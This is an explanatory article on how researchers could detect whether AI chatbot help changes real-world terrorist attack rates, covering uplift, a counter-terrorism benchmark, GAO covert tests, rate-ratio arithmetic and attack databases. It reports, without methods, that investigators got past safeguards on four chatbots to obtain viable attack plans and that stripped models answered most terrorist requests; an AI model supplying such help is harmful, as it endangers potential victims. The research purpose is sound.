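# Detecting whether AI assistance changes real-world rates of terrorist attacks

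## What is being asked, and why tests of chatbots do not answer it

In terrorism research, AI assistance means using a general-purpose AI system, usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, to prepare or carry out an attack. Terrorists have used AI in planning attacks since at least 2023, according to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology. Whether this has changed how often attacks happen, how skilled they are, or how many people they kill is a separate empirical question. Answering it requires counting attacks and estimating the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without AI assistance. The best-known studies of AI and terrorism instead measure what chatbots write when researchers pose as attackers.

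Both "AI assistance" and "terrorist attack" need definitions. A common starting point for defining terrorism is the Global Terrorism Database, compiled by START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland. START includes an incident only if someone other than a state intentionally used or threatened violence, and if at least two of three conditions hold. The conditions are that the act had a political, economic, religious or social goal; that there is evidence of an intention to coerce, intimidate or send a message to an audience wider than the immediate victims; and that the act fell outside what the laws of war allow. Under START's coding rules, profit alone does not count as an economic goal, and the second condition is met if any planner meant to intimidate or publicize, even if the people who carried out the attack did not know it.

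The definition therefore excludes armed robberies, massacres by a government's army and, in most cases, shootings by someone with a private grudge and no message for anybody else. But discussion of AI and terrorism often draws on a wider class of violence. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) cites mass shootings in Florida and Canada in which, according to authorities, gunmen used AI to plan. Even a complete terrorism database would omit some killings of that kind.

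AI assistance includes practical help with an attack, such as researching a target, translating documents or planning a journey, and conversations in which a chatbot encourages somebody who is already preparing violence. It does not include propaganda, although *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, names propaganda and recruitment among the areas where AI will matter most. AI-made propaganda could well raise the number of attacks, but the people it moves to violence may never have used a chatbot, so researchers would have to look for that effect in different evidence.

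### Four claims that run together

Public debate tends to merge four claims:

- A model will answer a dangerous question.
- The answer is more useful than what the same person could have found with a web search.
- People who are planning attacks obtain such answers and use them.
- More attacks follow, or worse ones.

Only the last is a claim about terrorism rates, and it does not follow from the others. A model may answer a dangerous question with material that any search engine would have found. A useful answer may never reach anyone with violent plans. And an attacker may take a chatbot's advice but carry out much the same attack as he would have without it.

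The advantage that AI gives is usually called uplift, meaning how much better a person does a harmful task with AI than with the other means available to them. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) describes it as the difference between what someone could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model supplies. He counts gains in speed and reliability as well as outcomes that were previously out of reach, and notes that confident nonsense provides no uplift. Uplift depends on the person as much as on the model, since an explanation that helps a novice a lot may add nothing to what a trained chemist knows.

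Even when AI gives some attackers real uplift, the total number of attacks can rise by a smaller proportion, or fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a country plan attacks in a given year and each has a 10 percent chance of carrying one out. The expected number of attacks is ten. If 20 of them use a chatbot that raises their chance to 15 percent, the expected total becomes 80 × 0.10 + 20 × 0.15 = 11. The chatbot makes its users 50 percent more likely to succeed but adds only one expected attack a year, a 10 percent rise. If the chat records also lead police to some of the 20, and the average chance across that group falls to 5 percent, the expected total is nine, even though the chatbot still helped its users with the task.

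### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

On July 1, 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, released the first benchmark built specifically for this kind of misuse. Its announcement, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), gives the main results. Hadley, who directs both the organization and the benchmark, describes the design more fully.

The team graded almost 2,500 responses from 27 models. Four were closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's own service. The other 23 were open-weight, meaning anyone with enough computing power can download them and run them privately. Third parties had stripped the safety training from two of the open-weight models. The pilot's prompts covered 26 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, from a list of about 150. Every prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no second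 attempt after a refusal.

A model can comply with a request and still tell the user nothing new, so the team also compared the models' answers with web search. An automated agent ran equivalent searches and pooled what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and the team graded the difference between those results and the model's answer. By this standard, about a third of the responses gave usable help. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and in another 15 percent of cases they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Hadley also reports that 15 of the 27 models produced at least one response on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information.

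Compliance varied considerably around the averages. Models refused about 80 percent of prompts on explosives but only about a third in some other weapons categories. Compliance ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on how a request was worded, even when its technical content stayed the same. The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests.

This is good evidence that models answer dangerous questions, and fair evidence that some of their answers are better than search results. Hadley calls every figure a lower bound because an ordinary user would keep trying after a refusal. That is reasonable for what a persistent person could extract from these 27 models, but not for the help that attackers actually get. The one-third figure is a share of responses to prompts that researchers chose, pooled across models without regard to how many people use each one. Nobody knows how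 closely that mix resembles what people planning attacks ask, or which systems they use. The search comparison also covers only the texts themselves. It would take an experiment with people to find out whether an untrained person working alone would do better with the model's answer than with the search results.

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five of more than 130 models had failed a later, larger round of Tech Against Terrorism's test. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject. That bar is sensible for a safety test, where a single lapse may matter, but it means the failure rate does not estimate how often a would-be attacker gets help, let alone how often an attack follows.

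### The GAO investigation

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, took on a harder task than the benchmark, which graded single answers. GAO's investigators tried to obtain whole attack plans and then checked whether the plans would work. GAO released the findings on November 18 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

GAO consulted experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It then identified the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The companies did not know about the tests. Each platform produced plans with methods and specific locations in less than 12 hours. The investigators triggered safeguards on all four platforms and got around them every time.

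GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including, according to ABC News, the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. It concluded that all four platforms had supplied enough information to plan and execute an attack. According to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026), investigators who visited the sites also found mistakes. One plan put roads in the wrong place, and in another case high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

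All four companies responded that they had improved their products since the tests in the spring. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's findings. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company went through more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had drawn benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections toward something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who spoke for GAO, replied that the investigators still got what they were after. Both accounts can be accurate, because a refusal rate is a poor measure of what a persistent user can obtain.

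GAO's most relevant finding for attack rates is that the platforms turned information that was not new into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months." If the same is true for real attackers, that time saving is uplift. But the design cannot establish this. GAO ran four tests, one per platform, and all four used AI, so it did not measure how long the same investigators would take to plan the same attacks with a search engine. The investigators were also professionals with access to experts, and GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

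### From a plan to an attack

GAO's conclusion begins with the condition "Had we been malicious actors and carried out the plans generated by AI." Attack rates depend mostly on whether people have malicious intent and carry out their plans, which neither test could observe.

In both studies, researchers asked the questions rather than real users. Prompting a chatbot cannot show how many people plan attacks, consult a chatbot and act on its answers. Hadley, who thinks the danger is serious, concedes that the literature on AI safety covers technical possibilities at length but has little on which of them terrorists will probably take up. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. Those cases show that AI has been used, but not how many of the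 deaths would have occurred without it.

A plotter with a plan still has to carry out the attack. CSIS points out that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics, and that advanced operations also need money, trust and organization. A better plan may reduce some of these obstacles but removes none of them. Chatbots could matter a great deal if most plotters were held back by a lack of information, but much less if they were held back by a lack of nerve and competence.

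The tests also provide little evidence about what attackers would do without a chatbot's help. According to CSIS, guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of all terrorist attacks in the last decade, and many attacks with such weapons take little technical skill. If a chatbot refuses to help, an attacker can use another source or choose a method that doesn't require a chatbot. Indian investigators reportedly allege that the main accused in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned from both YouTube and ChatGPT. If so, the bombing might still have happened without ChatGPT.

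The tests also leave out police and intelligence services. GAO's investigators faced no risk of arrest. A real plotter who uses a closed model leaves a record with a company that can see what he asks, and he may draw attention that he would have avoided in a library. A plotter who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no such record. AI could therefore raise or lower the share of plots that police stop, and the effect may differ by type of model.

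Some of these omissions may make the tests understate the danger. Hadley argues that the debate focuses too much on a single decisive disclosure, when a long series of exchanges may help an attacker in small steps, by correcting a misunderstanding, overcoming a hesitation, or giving the sense that somebody is taking the project seriously. A benchmark of single questions would miss these effects, so a model could be rated safe on every test of dangerous knowledge and still contribute to an attack.

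### Why analysts disagree, and what depends on the answer

Specialists who have read much the same evidence disagree about whether AI has changed the threat. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) argue in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that chatbots make some terrorist activities more efficient, but that evidence of a significant gain in operational capability is limited. They consider many of the feared uses still hypothetical. Hadley agrees with nearly all of their reasoning but reaches the opposite conclusion, because if terrorists favor tools that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, as Glazzard and his colleagues hold, then an open-weight model without safeguards is close to ideal for them. CSIS takes a position between the two and expects "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors" rather than a wave of sophisticated attacks.

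The dispute is about adoption of AI and what holds attackers back, and better chatbot tests would not settle either point. None of these three works estimates an effect on attack rates. We would expect to find "limited evidence" of an effect whether AI had changed nothing or its effect had not yet been measured properly.

The answer affects which dangers AI developers should test for. GNET argues that AI labs focus on weapons of mass destruction, high-yield explosives, cyberattacks and models that act against their makers' wishes, and give too little weight to terrorists' misuse of AI. If chatbots mainly help lone attackers with ordinary weapons, safeguards designed for rare catastrophes will miss most of the harm. If chatbots help very few attackers, stricter refusals would burden legitimate users and barely improve safety.

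Legislators are already acting without an estimate. Nextgov's *Lawmaker calls for GAO review of threat actors weaponizing AI* (2026) reported that Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, wrote to GAO in March 2026 that the challenges of countering AI-enabled threats "are not well understood." GAO accepted his request for a further review, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. By then the House had passed his bill to require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI, but the Senate had not voted on it. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the covert tests and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans hearings on AI risks for January 2027.

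Counter-terrorism money spent on one cause of violence is not available for another. If attacks rise because of a war or a new extremist movement and officials blame chatbots, they will pay for the wrong remedy. They could also take a steady number of attacks as proof that AI does no harm, when better policing has hidden AI's effect.

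## Stating exactly which change is to be detected

The number of people whom terrorists kill in a year depends on how many people are willing to attack, how many of them start a plot, how many plots end in an attack, and how many people each attack kills. AI could raise or lower any of these, so the question of whether it has changed terrorism is really several questions. Writing the chain as a product separates them:

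deaths = people willing to attack × share who start a plot × share of plots completed × deaths per completed attack

The first three terms alone give the number of attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a country are willing to attack, 10 percent of them start a plot each year, 10 percent of plots end in an attack, and each attack kills two people. The expected yearly totals are 100 plots, ten attacks and 20 deaths.

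### How AI could change each link

A chatbot might strengthen someone's wish to attack by agreeing with them, or weaken it by arguing against it. Euronews (2026) reported that in a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, Anthropic's Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent of its responses, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek did so only occasionally. The test measured only what the chatbots wrote, so it doesn't show whether discouragement works on a person who intends to kill.

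AI could also lead more people who are willing to carry out an attack to start plotting one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) points out that a manual cannot answer follow-up questions. A human mentor can, but each conversation might expose the plot to an informant or to surveillance. A chatbot can answer them without involving anyone else. Chatbots that run on a company's servers offer less secrecy, however. OpenAI's software flags conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others, and human reviewers can report an imminent threat to the police, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*. A would-be attacker who knows this may avoid chatbots or become too afraid to go ahead.

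AI advice makes a plot already under way more or less likely to be completed, depending on how good the advice is. One of the AI-written plans in GAO's covert tests put roads in the wrong place, an error that a real attacker might have discovered only on the day of the attack. The provider may also alert law enforcement. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that OpenAI referred more than 200 cases in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison.

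A referral to the police does not show that an attack was prevented. In March 2026 a Florida man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reviewed the chats and alerted the FBI, and local police arrested him, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, a report from the South Korean outlet iNews24. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. His motive was a private grudge, not terrorism, and his lawyer said he owned no guns, so nobody knows whether the referral saved a life. Before the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed eight people, an OpenAI employee had flagged the attacker's use of ChatGPT, but local media reported that the authorities never heard about it.

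Chat logs can also serve as evidence after an arrest. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 75 in the previous six months. These figures are not limited to terrorism, but they show that investigators are asking for such records more often. A conviction based on chat logs comes too late to affect the plot in question, but it may reduce the number of willing attackers at large the next year. Police could also use AI themselves, for example to sort tips or search seized phones, and so stop plots by people who never used a chatbot.

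Chatbot advice on when and where to strike could raise the number of deaths per attack. A chatbot could also lower it by encouraging a novice to try something beyond his abilities when a simpler attack would have killed more people. Kempkey and colleagues expect physical obstacles to limit any increase. They note that anyone could find bomb-making instructions for decades, yet sophisticated attacks did not become common, because carrying out the plan was harder than finding the instructions.

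These effects can cancel. Suppose AI leads more people to start plots, raising the number of plots from 100 to 125, while alerts and bad advice cut the completion rate from 10 to 8 percent. The country still has ten attacks, but its police have 115 failed plots to deal with instead of 90. An analyst who looked only at attacks would find no change.

A change in one link can also look like a change in another. Suppose AI does nothing for the original 100 plotters but draws in 25 novices who would not have started without it, and 4 percent of the novices succeed. Attacks rise from 10 to 11, but the completion rate falls from 10 percent to 8.8 percent. The rate falls only because the mix of plotters has changed, so the fall is not evidence that AI gives bad advice.

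### An example of separate forecasts

Kempkey and colleagues use a shorter chain in their study of whether wars outside the great powers increase the risk of catastrophe as AI improves. They define expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as attempt rate × success rate × severity, and judge separately how likely AI-assisted planning is to raise each term. Their ratings use standard terms from British intelligence, and the percentages below come from the UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment*.

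| Term | Chance of an increase in the near term | Chance of an increase in the future |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Realistic possibility (about 40 to just under 50%) | Likely or probable (about 55 to 75%) |
| Success rate | Realistic possibility (about 40 to just under 50%) | Likely or probable (about 55 to 75%) |
| Severity | Unlikely (about 25 to 35%) | Realistic possibility (about 40 to just under 50%) |

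The later ratings are higher because Kempkey and colleagues expect AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as give advice, to take over some of the practical work. They have moderate confidence in these judgments, which assume that violent groups get access to capable enough systems.

The percentages express confidence that a term will rise, not how far, so multiplying them would not forecast harm. A "realistic possibility" is slightly less likely than not, so on the near-term ratings, the chance that AI-assisted planning leaves attempts unchanged or reduces them is a little over half. The forecasts also concern only catastrophic attacks, so a rise in stabbings by lone attackers would neither confirm nor refute them. Even so, separate forecasts are easier to check than a general warning, because if attempts rose while severity stayed flat, readers could see which forecast was right.

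### The rate ratio

The standard measure of an effect on the number of attacks is the rate ratio, R, which is the attack rate with AI available divided by what the rate would have been in the same place and period without it. An R of 1 means no effect, 1.10 means 10 percent more attacks, and 0.90 means 10 percent fewer.

Nobody can observe the denominator of that fraction. The previous year's count can stand in for it, but may be a poor estimate. Suppose a country had 12 attacks in the year before chatbots arrived and 10 in the year after. In between, a war that had been motivating attackers ended, which alone would have cut the count to 8. R is then 10 ÷ 8, or 1.25, so AI raised the number of attacks by a quarter even though the count fell from 12 to 10.

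"Without AI" also needs a definition. If it means a world with no AI at all, police lose their AI tools too, and whatever those tools prevent counts as part of AI's effect. A legislator who wants to know whether public chatbots are dangerous would do better to compare against a world where police keep their tools but attackers have no chatbots. Police AI is then a rival explanation for a fall in attacks. Alerts from chatbot companies count as part of the effect under both definitions, because there would be no alert without the chat.

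A testable question also names a population, a period, an exposure and an outcome. One example is how the general availability of chatbots changed the number of completed attacks in the United States and the European Union between January 2024 and December 2026, counting only attacks that meet START's criteria for terrorism and were carried out by people acting without an organization's direction.

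Whether an effect of AI can be detected can depend on which countries are counted. Kempkey and colleagues cite recent editions of the Global Terrorism Index, an annual report, in which countries in conflict account for about 90 percent of attacks and 98 percent of terrorism deaths. If AI doubled terrorism deaths everywhere else, the world total would rise by only 2 percent, and a change in a single large insurgency could hide that increase.

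The period matters because chatbots keep improving. If AI had no effect for two years and then raised attacks by 50 percent in the third, a study that pooled three otherwise similar years would report a rise of about 17 percent, which is wrong for each year. Exposure can mean that chatbots were available in a country or that a particular attacker used one, which require different data. The outcome might be plots, completed attacks or deaths, and a result for one does not carry over to the others because of the chain.

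### Effects on users and effects on the total

Three questions sound alike but have different answers. How much does AI change the chance that a person who uses it will carry out an attack? How much does it change the total number of attacks? And what share of attacks would not have happened without it?

The first question is about uplift. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives a comparable definition for computer attacks, the expected probability of success with AI divided by the expected probability without it. For terrorism, let r be the same kind of ratio for the whole path from being willing to attack to completing an attack. An r of 1.5 means AI makes its users 50 percent more likely to complete an attack.

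To get from r to R, let N be the number of would-be attackers and q the chance that each would carry out an attack without AI. The expected number of attacks without AI is Nq. Now let a share p of them use AI. The non-users still account for N(1 − p)q attacks, while the users account for Nprq. Adding these and dividing by Nq gives

R = (1 − p) + pr = 1 + p(r − 1)

The overall change in attacks is smaller than the change among AI users because not all plotters use AI. With p = 0.2 and r = 1.5, R is 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 1.10, the same 10 percent rise as in the earlier example of 100 plotters. Distinguishing a 10 percent change from chance requires data on many more attacks than distinguishing a 50 percent change.

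Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for exposures such as smoking. For example, *Population attributable fraction*, a paper on estimating how many deaths a risk factor causes, divides deaths between exposed and unexposed people. The wider method dates to a formula Levin introduced in 1953, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*.

The answer to the third question is less obvious. In the country with 1,000 willing people, each has a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack. If 200 of them use AI and their chance rises to 1.5 percent, they carry out three attacks instead of two, while the other 800 carry out eight. Investigators would then find AI use in three of 11 cases, or 27 percent, although AI added only one attack, or 9 percent of the total. In general, the share of AI users' attacks that AI added is (R − 1) ÷ R, where R is their chance of attacking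 with AI divided by their chance without it. Lists of attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot give the larger figure, 27 percent in this example, and investigators may not be able to tell from the case files which of the three attacks was the extra one.

Even the 9 percent is a net figure. AI might have caused two of the three attacks and prevented a different attack. The total would still be 11, but two of those attacks, rather than one, would not have happened without AI. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases using attack counts alone, so (R − 1) ÷ R is a minimum for the share of attacks that AI caused.

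### When the dilution formula fails

The formula assumes, among other things, that AI does not change the number of would-be attackers. If chatbots uniformly reduced that number by 10 percent by talking people out of violence, the result would be 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99, and the total would barely change.

Another assumption is that users and non-users would have been equally dangerous without AI. If chatbots appeal mostly to novices, the 20 percent who use them might have accounted for only 10 percent of attacks without AI. The right value for p is then 0.1, and R falls to 1.05. If AI users are the most determined plotters, R is higher than 1.10. An analyst also cannot estimate r simply by comparing the success of users and non-users, since the two groups may have differed from the start.

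The formula also assumes that AI does not affect non-users. This assumption fails when police use AI or when a plotter passes a chatbot's advice to an accomplice.

Calculating r from R also requires knowing p. An R of 1.10 could mean that a fifth of would-be attackers use AI and become 50 percent more likely to attack, or that a twentieth use it and become three times as likely to attack. In the first case, a general change to a provider's models might do more good, while in the second the provider would have reason to search for a few very dangerous users.

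### Switching between methods

When one method of attack becomes easier or harder, attackers may switch to it or away from it, which researchers call substitution. The best-known evidence concerns airport security. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988 to model several types of attack together and test whether each changed when governments introduced new security measures. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that the replacement was one for one, so the total number of incidents did not change.

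Embassy security had a similar result. When the United States fortified its missions, attacks on them fell, but assassinations of officials and military personnel outside the compounds rose, according to a US National Science Foundation (NSF) account of Sandler and Enders' work.

Suppose chatbots make one method easier, and attacks using it rise from four a year to six while all others fall from six to four. A study of that method alone would report a 50 percent increase, but the total would still be ten. Deaths might still change if the favored method is more or less lethal than those it replaces. The parallel with Enders and Sandler is imperfect because they studied transnational terrorism, much of it by organized groups, and measures that made attacks harder rather than easier. A lone attacker with one weapon may have few other methods to switch to. But their results are reason enough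 to count all attacks, as well as those using any method that AI is supposed to help with.

AI can also change when attacks happen. If it cuts planning from months to days, as GAO's tests suggest it might, some attacks that would have happened next year will happen this year. The count will rise and then dip, and researchers who stop counting before the dip will mistake the shift for a lasting increase.

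### Fixing the analysis in advance

These choices give an analyst many chances to find an effect by accident. Four outcomes in five regions make 20 tests. If AI has had no effect and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one crosses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Trying several starting dates, such as the release of ChatGPT or of a later model, makes an alarming result even easier to produce. An analyst who wants a reassuring result can choose an outcome that did not change.

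The usual protection is advance registration, in which researchers deposit a dated public plan before they see the data. In it, they would name one main outcome and state the population, period and exposure. They would also explain how they will estimate the attack rate without AI, how they will treat attacks in which AI use is discovered years later, and, if sophistication is an outcome, what rule they will use to score it. They can still explore other outcomes if they report them as exploratory.

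Registration gives less protection for attacks that have already happened, because analysts know roughly which years were bad and which attackers used ChatGPT. Covering only attacks after the plan's registration date avoids this problem but means waiting for new data. The analysis should test for a fall in attacks as well as a rise, since providers' alerts and police tools could reduce attacks by more than AI's help to attackers increases them.

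## Choosing a record of attacks and setting the base rate

A registered plan must also name the record that will supply the attack counts. Ideally, that record would cover the years before and after chatbots became common, use one definition and one method throughout, and list the plots that police stopped. No existing database does all of this, so analysts have to choose the one whose weaknesses matter least for their question.

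The best-known record is START's Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which holds more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. TerrorismTracker, a commercial database from the risk intelligence company Dragonfly, supplies the data for the *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an annual report by the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank in Sydney. The *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) compiles figures that member states send to Europol, the EU's police agency. ACLED and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) record armed conflict more broadly.

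| Record | Coverage | What it counts | Delay | Access | Foiled plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTD | World, 1970–2020, without 1993 | Attacks by nonstate actors that meet START's criteria | No new data | Free on request, no republication | No, but failed attacks are in |
| TerrorismTracker | World, since 2007 | Terrorist incidents and plots in open sources | Daily updates; Index totals after about three months | Subscription; Index totals free | Yes |
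| Europol | EU, annual | Offenses that each member state classes as terrorism | About six months | Free, mostly totals | Yes, as a separate category |
| ACLED | World, starting year varies by region | Political violence and protest, with no terrorism label | Weekly updates | Registration | Rarely |
| UCDP | World, since 1989 | Deadly organized violence | Yearly, with provisional monthly data | Free | No |

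ACLED and UCDP are most useful in war zones. UCDP includes violence by organized groups and governments that kills at least 25 people in a year, so a lone attacker who kills three people in a European city does not appear. ACLED includes a wider range of events, but an analyst who uses it has to decide which of them are terrorism.

START also built a database of terrorism and targeted violence in the United States. Targeted violence means planned attacks that may have no political aim, such as many school shootings. The database would have suited a study of chatbots well, because several of the killings that started the public debate were targeted violence. The Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the database in March 2025, and START later sold the data to academics.

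The databases also differ in how much evidence they require. The GTD requires at least one high-quality source and gives priority to reports published some time after the attack, according to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*. Dragonfly says in *Reliable data on terrorist incidents globally* that it has two independent sources for each of more than 68,500 incidents and 1,750 plots. The two-source rule keeps out rumors, but it may also miss small attacks in places with few reporters.

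### The end of the Global Terrorism Database

According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, START lost funding for data collection partway through 2021's data. The published series of the GTD ends in 2020, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the GTD contains no attacks from the period when a chatbot could have affected attack rates.

The GTD can still show how much attack counts varied before chatbots existed, which an analyst needs to know before calling a later change unusual. But it cannot supply the later data for a before-and-after comparison, and adding another database to the end of it could create a false change. HSToday's *The Crucial Role of Open Source Data in Combating Terrorism* gives totals for 2022 from two sources. The Global Terrorism Index had 3,955 attacks and 6,701 deaths, while GRID, a database kept by the Global Terrorism Trends and Analysis Center, had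 7,341 attacks and 21,943 deaths. An analyst who used the first source up to 2022 and the second afterward would find that attacks had risen by 86 percent and deaths had more than tripled, even if neither had changed.

### When a change of method looks like a change in violence

The same thing can happen inside a single database. If a record captures a share c of all attacks, then

recorded change = actual change × (c after ÷ c before)

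Suppose 100 attacks take place every year. Researchers who reconstruct one year long afterward find only 70, because some local news archives have been lost. Researchers who follow the next year's news as it appears find 90. The recorded total rises by 29 percent, although the number of attacks is the same.

The GTD has three breaks of this kind. Until 1997, staff at Pinkerton, a private security company, recorded attacks on index cards as they happened. (The cards for 1993 were lost before START received the collection.) START's researchers and partners assembled the data for 1998 to 2007 largely in retrospect, when some media sources were no longer available. The number of recorded attacks drops between 1997 and 1998. In April 2008, START began working with a new partner institute to record attacks as they happened, and in 2012 the University of Maryland took over the whole process with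 new tools and workflows. The counts rose after both changes. START warns that differences in the level of attacks before and after January 1, 1998, April 1, 2008 and January 1, 2012 may come partly from data collection, and tells researchers to adjust for them.

The usual adjustment is to include a separate baseline for each collection period in the statistical model. This removes the artificial jump, but it also removes any real jump on the same date. A break in late 2022 or 2023 could therefore make a study of chatbots impossible, although a break in 2012 would matter little. The safest protection is to have the old and new teams independently code the same months, so that c can be compared directly.

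AI itself could cause the next break in the data. The center behind GRID already uses text-analysis software on reports in many languages, and the teams running other databases could use language models to search local news more thoroughly. If they did so while attackers were also starting to use chatbots, recorded attacks would rise just when an analyst was looking for an effect.

### The figures for 2025

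According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, terrorists carried out 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025, or about eight a day, and killed 5,582 people. Attacks fell by almost 22 percent from 2024, and deaths fell by 28 percent. The West, a group of countries that includes the United States, much of Europe and Australia, had 32 attacks in 2023, 52 in 2024 and 53 in 2025, compared with a peak of 176 in 2017. Deaths there rose from 15 in 2024 to 57 in 2025.

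The counts are more reliable than some of the averages printed beside them. The Institute puts the deadliness of Western attacks in 2017 at about 3.5 deaths per attack and describes a decline to just over one in 2025. Its own counts show a rise:

| The West | Attacks | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 176 | 146 | 0.83 |
| 2024 | 52 | 15 | 0.29 |
| 2025 | 53 | 57 | 1.08 |

The Institute gives a worldwide figure of 1.8 deaths per attack for 2025, but 5,582 deaths divided by 2,944 attacks is 1.9. It also says that 98 percent of terrorism deaths in 2025 occurred in countries in conflict, but its figures for wars (3,824) and minor conflicts (1,313) add up to 92 percent. Earlier editions have similar inconsistencies. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2024* (2024) reports that 16 of the West's attacks in 2023 occurred in the United States, but a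 few sentences later gives the American total as seven. Analysts should calculate ratios from the counts, and should go back to the incident records for the American total in 2023.

A correct percentage can mislead when the starting year was unusual. Deaths in the West rose by 280 percent in 2025, but from a very low level. The Institute records 990 deaths and 1,449 attacks in the West from 2007 to 2025, an average of 52 deaths and 76 attacks a year. Compared with those averages, 2025 had a fairly ordinary number of deaths and a low number of attacks. Two attacks, in New orleans and at Bondi Beach in Sydney, accounted for about half of that year's deaths.

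Past totals also change between editions. In 2024 the Institute reported 23 Western attacks for 2023, which it later raised to 32. The 52 attacks in 2024 were a rise of 126 percent from the original figure, but 63 percent from the revised one. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2025* (2025) first put the world total for 2024 at 3,492. The 2025 total was 16 percent below that, but the reported fall was 22 percent, which implies that the Institute has since raised the 2024 total to roughly 3,770. Both years in a comparison should therefore come from the same edition, although even then the latest year has had less time for corrections.

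A study should list its countries by name, because regional definitions can be inconsistent and can change between editions. The 2025 edition lists 67 attacks in Europe in 2024 but only 52 in the whole of the West, so its "Europe" must include countries that its "West" leaves out. The 2026 edition redrew several regions.

The Index's headline scores, which rank countries from 0 to 10, are a poor tool for detecting change. The Institute adds up a country's attacks, deaths, injuries and hostages with different weights, then averages the results over five years. The current year has a weight of 16 out of 31, and the four previous years have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. If a country's yearly total had been steady at 100 and jumped to 150, the average would be

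(16 × 150 + 15 × 100) ÷ 31 ≈ 126

A 50 percent jump thus becomes a 26 percent rise. The Institute then converts this to a logarithmic scale on which half a point represents an increase of about 78 percent, so the country's score would rise by only about 0.2 points. That may suit the Institute's aim of measuring terrorism's lasting psychological impact, but it hides the sudden changes that researchers studying AI would be looking for.

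### How the definition moves the count

The Institute includes attacks on soldiers, which some definitions of terrorism would treat as acts of war. In the deadliest attack of 2025, gunmen from the jihadist group JNIM killed about 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso. Terrorism deaths in that country fell by 45 percent that year, from 1,532 to 846. Civilian deaths fell by 84 percent, from 996 to 157, while deaths among police and soldiers rose by 53 percent, from 419 to 643. The size of the recorded fall therefore depends on whether attacks on police and soldiers count as terrorism.

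The Institute also counts clashes between militant groups, such as a fight in Mali in 2023 in which JNIM claimed to have killed at least 60 Islamic State fighters. It excludes violence by governments, so the Taliban's attacks stopped counting as terrorism when they took power in Afghanistan in August 2021. This break in the data accounts for some of the later fall in Afghan figures. The Index also excludes crimes by Mexican drug cartels, and it recorded no terrorist attack in Mexico in 2024 despite one of the world's highest murder rates.

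In the West, the harder cases involve motive. The Institute could not tie 65 percent of Western attacks in 2024 to any group or ideology, compared with 40 percent in 2025. Attacks with a known group or ideology therefore rose from about 18 to about 32, while the total rose only from 52 to 53. Either count could be the right one to use. Requiring a known ideology better fits the usual idea of terrorism, but the Institute notes that some attacks lack a label only because little is known about them. Others may lack one because the attackers combined contradictory beliefs.

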